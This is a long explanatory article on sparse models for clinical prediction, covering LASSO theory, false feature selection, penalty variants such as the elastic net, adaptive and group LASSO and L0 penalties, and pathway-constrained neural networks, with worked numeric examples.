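# Sparse models for interpretable clinical prediction: LASSO and pathway-constrained networks

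## What a sparse clinical predictor is and what its interpretability promises

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. Doctors use such estimates to decide on further tests, treatment or monitoring. The inputs, called features, may include age, blood pressure, diagnosis codes or gene activity. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, and add that very few models reach routine practice. They blame small samples, incomplete reporting and the lack of a clear link to any clinical decision. Liew, Kovacs and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Variable Selection Algorithms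 in Prognostic Factor Research in Neck Pain*, call the "black-box" character of machine learning a significant barrier to its use in mainstream care, a reason that Collins and colleagues do not list.

Two groups of researchers have tried to build predictors that a doctor or a biologist can understand. One group penalises the coefficients of an ordinary regression model until most of them are exactly zero, and the LASSO is the best-known method for doing this. The other builds a neural network whose connections follow biological pathways, which are groups of genes and proteins that curated databases record as acting together in a cellular process. Both groups call their models sparse and interpretable, with different meanings for each word.

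### A model with three features

Suppose a hospital uses logistic regression, the usual statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the risk that a patient dies within 30 days of a heart attack. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant. The coefficients in this example are fictitious.

| Feature | Patient's value | Coefficient | Contribution |
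|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −5.0 |
| Age | 70 years | 0.07 per year | +4.9 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 120 mmHg | −0.02 per mmHg | −2.4 |
| Previous heart attack | yes (1) | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | | −2.0 |

The logistic function, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of −2.0 gives a risk of 1 / (1 + 7.39), or about 12%. A patient of the same age and blood pressure but with no previous heart attack has a sum of −2.5 and a risk of 7.6%. The coefficient of 0.5 always multiplies the odds of death by e^0.5, or about 1.65, but the change in risk depends on the starting sum. For example, adding 0.5 to a sum of zero raises the risk from 50% to 62%.

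### Whether the risks are right

These predicted risks can be judged separately on ranking and calibration. AUC, also called the c statistic, measures ranking. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 12 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of death of 12% will die.

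*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a model that ranked patients well but overestimated high risks. The model also predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using eight features. It was developed on 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial and tested on the trial's other 38,642. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. But the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the predicted risks with the outcomes and should equal 1, was 0.72, a sign that the predictions were too extreme. The model was accurate for predicted risks up to 15%, but when it predicted a risk above 30%, the true risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower. Riley and colleagues still think such a model could be useful, since a doctor would probably treat patients at high and very high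 risk the same way.

A model nearly always performs better on the patients it was fitted to than on anyone else, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in their data, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using a model of death after injury with 14 features, ten of them pure noise. Its AUC was 0.815 on all 20,207 patients. When they refitted it to small samples and tested it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

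Internal validation corrects for this within the original patient population, usually by repeating the whole model-building procedure on resampled data and measuring how much performance drops on the patients left out. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on new patients. According to *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025), internal validation checks for reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation checks whether the model generalizes to patients from another place or time and is useful for them.

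### Two kinds of sparsity

Overfitting is the main problem with gene and protein data. A laboratory can measure the activity of about 20,000 genes in one tumour, but a study may have only a few hundred patients. When a model has more coefficients than there are patients, infinitely many sets of coefficients can generally separate the patients who died from those who survived perfectly. The analyst can't choose among these sets from the data alone and has to add an assumption. Each kind of sparsity is such an assumption.

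The L1 penalty, which defines the LASSO, assumes that a few features carry most of the signal. It penalizes the sum of the model's absolute coefficients, which drives some of them to exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients form the selected set. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) illustrates the method by predicting the level of prostate specific antigen from eight clinical measures in men about to have prostate surgery. The LASSO kept three of the eight, so the prediction can be computed from cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion alone.

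But an L1 penalty does not guarantee a short list. Liew and colleagues compared eight selection methods on 3,001 patients with neck pain and 28 candidate parameters. For two of the three outcomes, the LASSO kept the most parameters, between 21 and 28. A stepwise method with adjusted p-values kept between four and eight, and the methods predicted about equally well.

A pathway network instead assumes that the documented relations between genes and processes are the ones that matter. With 10,000 genes and 1,000 pathway nodes, an ordinary neural network would connect every gene to every node, for a total of ten million connections. If each gene belongs to five pathways on average, the pathway network keeps 50,000 of those connections, or 0.5%. That is very sparse, but all 10,000 genes are still inputs, so a hospital would have to measure every one to use the network.

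*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off. The network can no longer represent arbitrary functions, but it should generalise better to the biological system it imitates. How worthwhile this is depends on the quality of the database, whereas the LASSO does not need one.

### From the LASSO to pathway networks

Tibshirani designed the LASSO as a compromise between two methods available in the 1990s. Best-subset selection gave short models, but a small change in the data could produce a very different subset. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients smoothly, was more stable but set none to zero. His simulations suggested that the LASSO combined the readability of subset selection with the stability of ridge regression. In 2005, Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced the elastic net, a variant that copes better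 with correlated features. The free software package glmnet has offered both since 2008 and reached version 5.0 in 2026. Its users have fitted LASSO models to data from hundreds of thousands of people, with hundreds of thousands of genetic variants each. Pathway networks are more recent. DCell, a model of yeast cells, came out in 2018, the "knowledge-primed" networks of Nikolaus Fortelny and Christoph Bock in 2020, and P-NET, for prostate cancer, in 2021.

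The LASSO is a routine tool, and pathway-constrained networks are less common. Selby and colleagues note that the search for biomarkers in a single type of molecular data often relies on penalised linear models, a class that includes the LASSO. Their systematic search for papers on pathway networks found 86 from 2018 to 2024, with growing adoption but no standard terminology, software or benchmarks. In *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) wrote that such methods were not yet mainstream in oncology.

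### Five promises

People who recommend sparse models promise some or all of the following:

1. A person can work out the prediction by hand.
2. The model needs few measurements.
3. The model identifies which features predict the outcome.
4. Its coefficients describe the disease.
5. Its internal nodes correspond to named biological processes.

The word "interpretable" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for using the word without defining it, and distinguished among its meanings. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably arrives at a single solution.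 Lipton treated *post-hoc explanations* separately, because they convey something useful about a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works, for example by pointing to similar past patients.

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its predictions by hand, and Lipton names LASSO models as the usual example. He also points out that simulatability depends on a model being small rather than linear, since a linear model with enough features is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, estimates that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The three-feature heart attack model is well within that limit, but a neck pain model with 21 parameters exceeds it, as does any network with thousands of genes.

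One reason to use few measurements is to reduce data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With three inputs, the figure would be about 3%. But a short list of inputs helps only if a clinic can obtain them. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 of which included at least one feature that primary care or an ordinary hospital would be unlikely to measure.

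Saying that the model *identifies* the predictive features is a stronger claim, because it implies that another sample of patients, or another reasonable method, would select roughly the same ones. Tibshirani's early results gave reason for caution. When he refitted his prostate model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the central 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight, one of the three features he had selected, included zero. In the neck pain study, all eight methods agreed on only three predictors for neck pain itself.

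The promise that coefficients reflect the disease is the one most likely to mislead a clinician. A coefficient describes exactly what the model does with a feature, but it may not describe the illness. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He also cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. Rudin similarly says that an explanation of a model concerns how the model works, not how the world works.

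Pathway networks are meant to be interpretable because their hidden nodes are named. Selby and colleagues explain that each hidden node maps to a gene or a pathway, whereas the hidden nodes in an ordinary neural network have no meaning assigned in advance. In Lipton's terms, this design aims for decomposability without simulatability. But a node's label only identifies the genes that feed into it, not what the node computes after training or how much the prediction depends on it. Wysocka and colleagues accept that even when the architecture resembles the biology, researchers must still apply post-hoc methods to find out which nodes matter.

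Rudin's main argument, which is against explaining opaque models after the fact, is therefore relevant to pathway networks. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. It may even rely on different features. For example, a simple model that imitates a recidivism score might use race, although the score itself uses only age and criminal history, because all three are correlated. The importance scores that researchers compute for pathway nodes also summarise the network without reproducing it, although they are not imitation models. Like the features in the recidivism example, genes in the same pathway are often correlated.

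She proposes building models that are readable from the beginning instead, and she denies that this usually reduces accuracy. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about the same on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but her team could correct the data after reading the models, which improved the predictions significantly. Wysocka and colleagues, by contrast, treat the trade-off between performance and interpretability as well known. Lipton worries that doctors' short-term trust in a transparent model could hinder better health care, and he warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy a prejudice against new methods.

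Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of data. Rudin's claim fits features such as age, blood pressure and previous illness well, since people chose them because they mean something. It less clearly fits 20,000 gene measurements, where neither the meaning of each feature nor its relation to the others is obvious. The builders of pathway networks hope that a database can supply both the meanings and the relations.

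## How an L1 penalty removes features from a model

The LASSO adds an L1 penalty to the quantity that ordinary regression minimises. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model, but it also causes many of the mistakes in feature selection.

### What the LASSO minimises

Suppose researchers have measured p features in n patients and want to predict a continuous outcome, such as the level of prostate specific antigen. Let yᵢ be the outcome of patient i, and xᵢⱼ that patient's value for feature j. The LASSO finds the constant β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to βₚ that minimise

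(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first part is half the average squared error of the predictions. The second part is the L1 penalty, weighted by the penalty strength λ. The method is ordinary least squares when λ is zero. If λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero and the model predicts the average outcome for everyone.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a different measure of error replaces the squared one. Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, write the quantity to minimise as

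−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the risk that the logistic function gives. A patient who dies after the model predicted a 12% risk adds −log(0.12), or 2.12, to the sum. If the model had predicted 50%, the same death would add only 0.69.

The constant β₀ is not penalised, because it only sets the average level of the predictions. The penalty on each of the other coefficients grows with its size, which depends on the feature's units. An age coefficient of 0.07 per year describes the same effect as 0.7 per decade, but the penalty on the per-decade coefficient is ten times as large. Analysts therefore usually standardise the features first, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1.

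The LASSO can also be written without a penalty term, as minimising the prediction error under the limit Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (Friedman, Hastie and colleagues, 2007) explains how the two forms correspond. If the penalised form gives coefficients whose absolute values add up to 1.8, setting t to 1.8 gives the same solution. The constrained form makes it easier to picture why some coefficients are zero. With two features, the allowed coefficients form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and the best-fitting allowed point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared coefficients instead, so its allowed region is a circle, which has no corners.

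### Soft thresholding

When the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the linear problem splits into a separate problem for each feature. Let b be the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give a feature. The LASSO then chooses the β that minimises

½(β − b)² + λ|β|

Suppose b is positive. A negative β makes both terms larger than they are at zero, so the solution must have β ≥ 0. In that range, the slope of the expression is β − b + λ. If b is larger than λ, the slope is zero at β = b − λ, which is the solution. Otherwise, the slope is positive for every positive β, so the solution is exactly zero. The same reasoning works for a negative b with the signs reversed. The LASSO therefore moves each coefficient towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero, which is called soft thresholding.

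Ridge regression replaces λ|β| with ½λβ². The slope becomes β − b + λβ, which is zero at β = b / (1 + λ). Ridge therefore divides every coefficient by the same number. With λ = 0.5, the two methods treat three features as follows:

| Unpenalised coefficient | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.20 |

The LASSO removes the third feature and ridge keeps all three because the two penalties treat very small coefficients differently. Moving the third coefficient from 0 to −0.01 improves the fit by about 0.003. That move adds 0.005 to the L1 penalty, which outweighs the better fit, so the LASSO leaves the coefficient at 0. It adds only 0.000025 to the ridge penalty, so ridge keeps the feature.

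The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. The second coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, even though the data contain no evidence that 0.8 was too large. This underestimation is the main cause of false selections.

### The path of solutions

Analysts rarely know in advance which λ they want, so they compute the solutions for a range of values, which together form the solution path. In the example above, all three coefficients are zero when λ is 2.0 or more. The first feature enters the model when λ falls below 2.0, the second below 0.8 and the third below 0.3. When λ is zero, all three coefficients have their unpenalised values.

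With correlated features, the coefficients affect one another and no longer follow separate thresholds. A feature can even enter the path and later drop out, so a longer selected set does not always contain the shorter ones. But soft thresholding is still the basic step of the calculation. Friedman and colleagues showed that a simple procedure called coordinate descent competes well with more elaborate algorithms:

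1. Start with any coefficients, such as all zeros.
2. Take one feature, and subtract from the outcome everything that the other features currently predict.
3. Find the least-squares coefficient of the feature on this remainder, and soft-threshold it by λ.
4. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling until the coefficients stop changing.

On data from 442 people with diabetes and ten features, the procedure reached the LASSO solution in 14 steps.

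The glmnet package, described in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010), fits the model over a sequence of λ values. It starts at the smallest λ that makes every coefficient zero and typically goes through 100 values down to a thousandth of that. Each solution is the starting point for the next, which saves a lot of computation. For logistic regression, the program repeatedly replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and solves the resulting penalised problem. It stops before λ reaches zero because, with more features than patients, the unpenalised coefficients would grow without limit.

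One example used measurements of 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia patients. Computing the full regularization path took under a second. Ridge gave all 3,571 genes a nonzero coefficient, while the LASSO could select at most 72. When there are more features than patients, the LASSO selects at most as many features as there are patients, however many are relevant.

### Two copies of the same measurement

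Suppose a data table contains the same blood test twice, under two names. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients. If the best sum is 1.0, the coefficients could be 1.0 and 0, 0 and 1.0, or 0.3 and 0.7. These all fit equally well and have the same L1 penalty, because their absolute values add up to 1.0. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that every split in which the coefficients have the same sign is a LASSO solution. Opposite signs increase the penalty. For example, 1.5 and −0.5 also add up to 1.0, but their absolute values add up to 2.0.

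Ridge has a single solution, which divides the coefficient equally, because the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5, while the squares of 1.0 and 0 add up to 1.0.

When two columns are identical, a LASSO program that uses coordinate descent may choose between them by column order. Suppose the unpenalised coefficient is 1.5 and λ is 0.5. Starting from zeros, the program gives the first copy a coefficient of 1.0. The second copy's coefficient on the residual is 0.5, which soft thresholding reduces to zero. Swapping the columns would give the other copy the 1.0. A doctor reading the result would see one blood test selected and another rejected, even though both columns contain the same test.

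Many features in real data are nearly identical. Richland and colleagues describe blocks of neighbouring genetic variants that carry very similar information, and clusters of genes whose activity rises and falls together. With such features, the LASSO usually has a unique solution, but small chance variations in the sample can determine which member of a group it keeps. Zou and Hastie considered this a serious flaw for gene selection, where they wanted a method to keep or drop a whole group together. Their elastic net therefore adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty.

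Two sparse models can select mostly different features and still make a similar number of errors. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) applied the LASSO and their own variant of it to data from an unpublished cancer study, with 559 protein markers from 81 people, 61 of whom had cancer. The LASSO selected 12 markers and the variant selected nine, with only two in common. On the test samples, the LASSO made four errors and the variant made three. Chatterjee and colleagues believe that data with so many features usually allow many different models with about the same error.

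So correlation harms selection much more than it harms prediction. Simulations in *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction* (2012) showed that the LASSO can predict well even when features are highly correlated, if λ is smaller than it would be for uncorrelated features. Ridge may still do better, since Zou and Hastie reported that it had generally predicted more accurately than the LASSO when correlations were high and patients outnumbered features.

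### When correlation brings in a false feature

Choosing arbitrarily between two copies of a useful test doesn't harm prediction. Selecting a feature that has no effect is a worse mistake. Theorists study this mistake by assuming that a linear model generated the data. They call features with nonzero coefficients in that model true, and the rest false. Nobody knows the true features of a real disease, or whether the linear model is right, but a method that fails under these assumptions is unlikely to do better without them.

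Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the LASSO can recover the true features. Imagine predicting a false feature from the true ones by ordinary regression. Multiply each coefficient by +1 if that true feature raises the outcome and by −1 if it lowers it, and then add up the results. The irrepresentable condition says that the total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every false feature. In matrix notation,

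|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the true features, C₂₁ contains those between the false and the true features, and β₁ contains the true coefficients.

If the condition holds with some margin, the probability that the LASSO selects exactly the true set approaches 1 as the number of patients grows, given a suitable λ. That probability does not approach 1 if the condition fails, even with the best λ for each dataset.

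Suppose a model has two independent true features, both with positive effects, and a false feature that has a correlation of r with each. Because the true features are independent, regressing the false feature on them gives coefficients of r and r, so the condition is 2r < 1. It holds at r = 0.4 and fails at r = 0.6.

Shrinkage can let a false feature into the model even when there are so many patients that chance plays no role. Suppose the model contains only the two true features, and a false feature has correlation r with each. Soft thresholding makes each true feature's coefficient too small by λ, so part of its effect, of size λ, remains unexplained. The false feature's coefficient on these two unexplained parts is rλ + rλ, or 2rλ. It enters the model if 2rλ is greater than λ, which happens whenever 2r is greater than 1. This condition depends on neither λ nor the number of patients,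 so adjusting the penalty or adding patients does not help.

If both true effects are 1 and r is 0.6, the path can be worked out exactly:

| λ | Each true feature | False feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The false feature enters first, because it reflects both causes of the outcome and so predicts better than either true feature alone. A medical example might be a marker of general inflammation that rises with two unrelated diseases. The false feature leaves the model only when λ reaches zero. In a real sample it would stay even then, because an unpenalised fit would give every feature a nonzero coefficient.

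Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations, a correlation of 2/3 and true effects of 2 and 3. The LASSO selected the false feature first and never dropped it. When they changed the effect of 2 to −2 and kept the correlations the same, the contributions of the two true features cancelled and the LASSO could find the right set. To verify the condition, an analyst therefore needs to know which features are true and the signs of their effects, as well as the correlations.

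Zhao and Yu estimated how often the condition holds by drawing random correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held 83% of the time when four were true features and 1.3% of the time when 16 were. With 256 features, it held in about 20% of cases when 32 were true features and in none when 64 were. Hospital data are not random matrices, and Zhao and Yu also proved that the condition always holds for some regular patterns, such as correlations that fade steadily with the distance between features. But the only guarantee that covers every pattern requires all correlations to be below 1/9 when there are five true features. Lee, Rahnenführer and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Selection of Cancer Survival Signatures from High-Throughput Genomic Data*, write that such conditions usually fail in real situations.

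The difficulty comes more from the LASSO than from the data. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) argues that there is no fundamental reason why every selection method should need the condition. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), analysts can often select features better under much weaker conditions by deleting the small coefficients and refitting, or by using the adaptive LASSO, which penalises some features less than others. In the table above, deleting coefficients below 0.1 would give the right answer at λ = 0.1, but not at λ = 0.35.

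### False features without correlation

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) showed that the LASSO can select irrelevant features early on its path even when the features are independent and the effects are strong. The paper simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features. Of these, 200 had a true coefficient of 4, which was large compared with the noise standard deviation of 1. Ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares coefficients put all 200 true ones at the top.

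Over 100 repetitions, the LASSO selected on average only about 32 of the 200 true features before it selected a false one. By the time it had selected all 200, it had always selected at least 22 false features as well, and sometimes 54. On average, 15% of the selected features were false at that point.

Su and colleagues then proved that no choice of λ avoids this. Their theorem assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, that the numbers of patients and features grow in a fixed ratio, and that a fixed fraction of the features is true. Under these assumptions, for any given proportion of the true features that LASSO finds, there is a minimum proportion of false features among those it selects. This minimum applies even if the effects are enormous and the outcome contains no noise.

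Su and colleagues attribute the LASSO's false selections to what they call "shrinkage noise". The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficient of each selected true feature, which leaves part of that feature's effect unexplained. In any finite sample, a false feature has small chance correlations with the true ones. When hundreds of true features have unexplained effects, these correlations can add up to more than λ, and the LASSO then selects the false feature. A penalty on the number of features doesn't shrink coefficients, so it can separate true from false features perfectly when the effects are strong enough, but the computation may take exponentially long.

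The theorem assumes independent features, which are the easy case for the LASSO, so the researchers expect the problem to extend to more realistic data. It also assumes that the number of true features grows in proportion to the total, which makes the LASSO's task harder. In simulations with 1,000 observations, when only a handful of 1,000 features had very large effects, the LASSO selected all of them before any false one. The LASSO might therefore be safe for a disease that depends on three or four measurements, but not for one that depends on hundreds of genes.

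The theory can be too optimistic about ordinary sample sizes. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves that, for independent, normally distributed features, a sharp boundary separates the sample sizes at which the LASSO recovers the true set from those at which it fails. Su and colleagues cite a boundary of about 2k log p observations for k true features out of p, if the effects are strong enough. For 18 true features out of 1,000, that is 249 observations. They simulated this case with 250 observations and strong effects. When the LASSO had found all 18 true features, an average of 13.4% of the features it had selected were false. Without noise, the average was 1.7%, and the LASSO recovered the true set perfectly in 75% of the runs.

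### One λ for prediction, another for selection

Even where the LASSO could find the right features, the λ that predicts best is often too small to remove all the others. A calculation with soft thresholding shows why. Suppose that, of 1,000 uncorrelated, standardised features, ten have a true coefficient of 1.0 and the rest have a coefficient of zero. Least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1. The table compares two penalties, measuring prediction by the squared error that inaccurate coefficients add for an average new patient.

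| λ | Expected false features | Error from the ten true features | Error from the false features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.70 | almost 0 | 1.70 |

The best λ for prediction is about 0.2. At that value, the model keeps 45 false features, more than four-fifths of those selected, but their coefficients are tiny and do little harm to its predictions. The same λ controls both which features stay and how much their coefficients shrink. Doubling it removes nearly all the false features, but also takes another 0.2 off each of the ten coefficients that matter, which almost triples the error.

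Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that this conflict between predicting well and selecting the right features can persist however much data there is. In their example, one feature is correlated with the outcome and the others are noise. As the numbers of patients and features grow, the probability that the λ with the lowest prediction error selects the wrong set approaches 1. A larger λ can select the right set, under conditions that include one closely related to Zhao and Yu's. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, reached the same conclusion about tuning for prediction, and Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, cited the conflict as one reason to doubt the LASSO's selections.

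Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which estimates prediction error on patients left out of the fit. This is reasonable for prediction, but if they also publish the selected features as the ones that matter, the list will tend to be too long. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, recommends using the LASSO as a filter, because the models along its path are likely to include the true one plus some noise features. A second step can then choose among the remaining features and re-estimate their coefficients.

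## Choosing among the penalties

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to the plain LASSO, most of them to correct one of its faults. Nearly all keep the same measure of prediction error and change only the penalty added to it, so most of the formulas below show only the penalty.

### Elastic net

The elastic net deals with the LASSO's arbitrary choice between correlated features. Richland and colleagues write its penalty as

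λ Σⱼ [α|βⱼ| + (1 − α)βⱼ²]

α ranges from 0, which gives ridge regression, to 1, which gives the LASSO. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the two identical blood tests from the previous section each get a coefficient of 0.5, whereas the LASSO program gave 1.0 to one and 0 to the other. The elastic net can also select more features than there are patients.

The drawbacks are a longer list of selected variables and a second parameter to tune. The groups may also be less meaningful than they seem. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* points out that they come from patterns among the exposures, not from associations with the outcome. A harmless chemical can therefore enter the model because people are often exposed to it alongside a harmful one.

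On clinical data with few features, the choice of penalty often makes no difference. In *Development of a clinical tool to identify patients with early inflammatory arthritis*, which predicted job loss, the LASSO and the elastic net selected the same seven features. After the researchers dropped one of the seven, both methods had an AUC of 0.704, and ordinary logistic regression had 0.708. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* compared ridge, the LASSO and the elastic net on breast cancer data, but all three had an accuracy of 99.1%, so the data were too easy to classify to show which penalty is better.

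### Adaptive LASSO

The adaptive LASSO reduces the shrinkage of strong effects, which the previous section identified as the main cause of false selections. Its penalty is

λ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|, with wⱼ = 1/|bⱼ|^γ

Here bⱼ is a first estimate of the coefficient from another method, and γ is usually 1. A feature with a large first estimate gets a small weight, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient less. The table uses the three uncorrelated features from the previous section. Both penalties remove any feature whose unpenalised coefficient is smaller than 0.5, but the adaptive LASSO leaves the two remaining coefficients closer to their unpenalised values.

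| Unpenalised coefficient | LASSO, λ = 0.5 | Adaptive LASSO, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Zou proved that the adaptive LASSO has the oracle property, given good first estimates and a suitable λ. This means that, as the number of patients grows, the method selects exactly the true features and estimates their coefficients as accurately as if those features had been known in advance.

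González-Barquero, Lillo and Méndez-Civieta (2024), in *Comparing Lasso and Adaptive Lasso in High-Dimensional Data*, note that this proof does not cover data with more features than patients. Ordinary regression has no unique solution for such data, so the first estimates have to come from another method. Their dataset has 19,571 genetic and 25 clinical variables for 234 patients with an aggressive form of breast cancer. They propose calculating the weights from ridge regression, principal components, a separate regression on each feature, or a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees.

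The source of the weights can determine whether the adaptive LASSO works. The inflammation marker from the previous section has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two true causes. With plenty of patients, ordinary regression gives the marker a first estimate near zero, so the adaptive LASSO penalises it heavily and removes it. If the first estimates come from a separate regression on each feature, the marker's is 1.2 and each true cause's is 1.0. The marker then gets the lightest penalty of the three and is harder to remove than under the plain LASSO.

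### Groups of genes and trees of diagnosis codes

The LASSO ignores any prior grouping of the features, so it may select one gene from each of 20 pathways and leave a biologist with little to interpret. The group LASSO selects or removes whole groups. Its penalty is

λ Σ_g √p_g ‖β_g‖

where p_g is the number of features in group g, and ‖β_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. When the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to soft thresholding of the whole group. Suppose two pathways have four genes each and λ is 0.5:

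| Pathway | Unpenalised coefficients | LASSO | Group LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 |
| B | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The group LASSO keeps two weak genes in pathway A because the other genes there are strong, but it drops the one important gene in pathway B because the others there have no effect. The sparse-group LASSO adds an L1 penalty, which can remove weak genes from a pathway that stays in the model.

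Genes usually belong to several pathways, which complicates the penalty. If an analyst lists a gene in both pathways A and B, removing A sets the gene's coefficient to zero even when B stays in the model. One form of the overlapping-group LASSO avoids this by giving the gene a separate coefficient for each pathway and adding them up, so removing A deletes only A's share. But the model now contains the same measurement twice, and the penalty, not the data, determines how the gene's effect is split between the pathways, so the split isn't a biological finding.

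Diagnosis codes form a tree, in which a general code such as diabetes branches into specific complications. Many of the specific codes are too rare for a model to estimate their effects separately. Tree-LASSO applies the group penalty at every branching point:

λ Σᵥ wᵥ‖βᵥ‖

where βᵥ contains the coefficients of all the codes below point v, and wᵥ is a weight that the analyst sets. The model can then drop a whole branch or a single code.

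The tree can be built from data instead of taken from the official classification. *Prediction of conversion from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease* built one from Medicaid claims, based on how often codes occur in the same patients. The distance between two codes was 1 − n_jk/√(n_j n_k), where n_j and n_k count the occurrences of each code and n_jk counts how often they occur together. If one code occurs 40 times, another 90 times and both together 30 times, the distance is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. The paper then clustered codes by this distance and kept only branches with at most 50 codes.

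A tree penalty may remove few features. In *Tissue-specific identification of multi-omics features for pan-cancer drug response prediction*, a tree LASSO predicted how cancers respond to 147 drugs. It selected 79% of the gene-expression features in at least five of ten repetitions, and 95% in at least two.

### Limiting the number of features

An L0 penalty charges a fixed amount for each feature in the model:

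λ × (number of nonzero βⱼ)

Alternatively, the analyst can set a maximum number of features. Neither version shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. In the three-feature example, an L0 penalty that removes the feature with coefficient −0.3 would leave the other coefficients at 2.0 and 0.8.

The difficulty is computational. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, and no simple sequence of small steps is sure to find the best one. Two approximations are common in work on health records:

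- Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients to improve the fit, keeps the largest ones up to the chosen maximum, and sets the rest to zero.
- Broken adaptive ridge (BAR) repeats a ridge regression, dividing each squared coefficient in the penalty by its squared value from the previous round. Small coefficients face a growing penalty and collapse to zero. Once the others stop changing, each ratio is 1, so the penalty simply counts the features.

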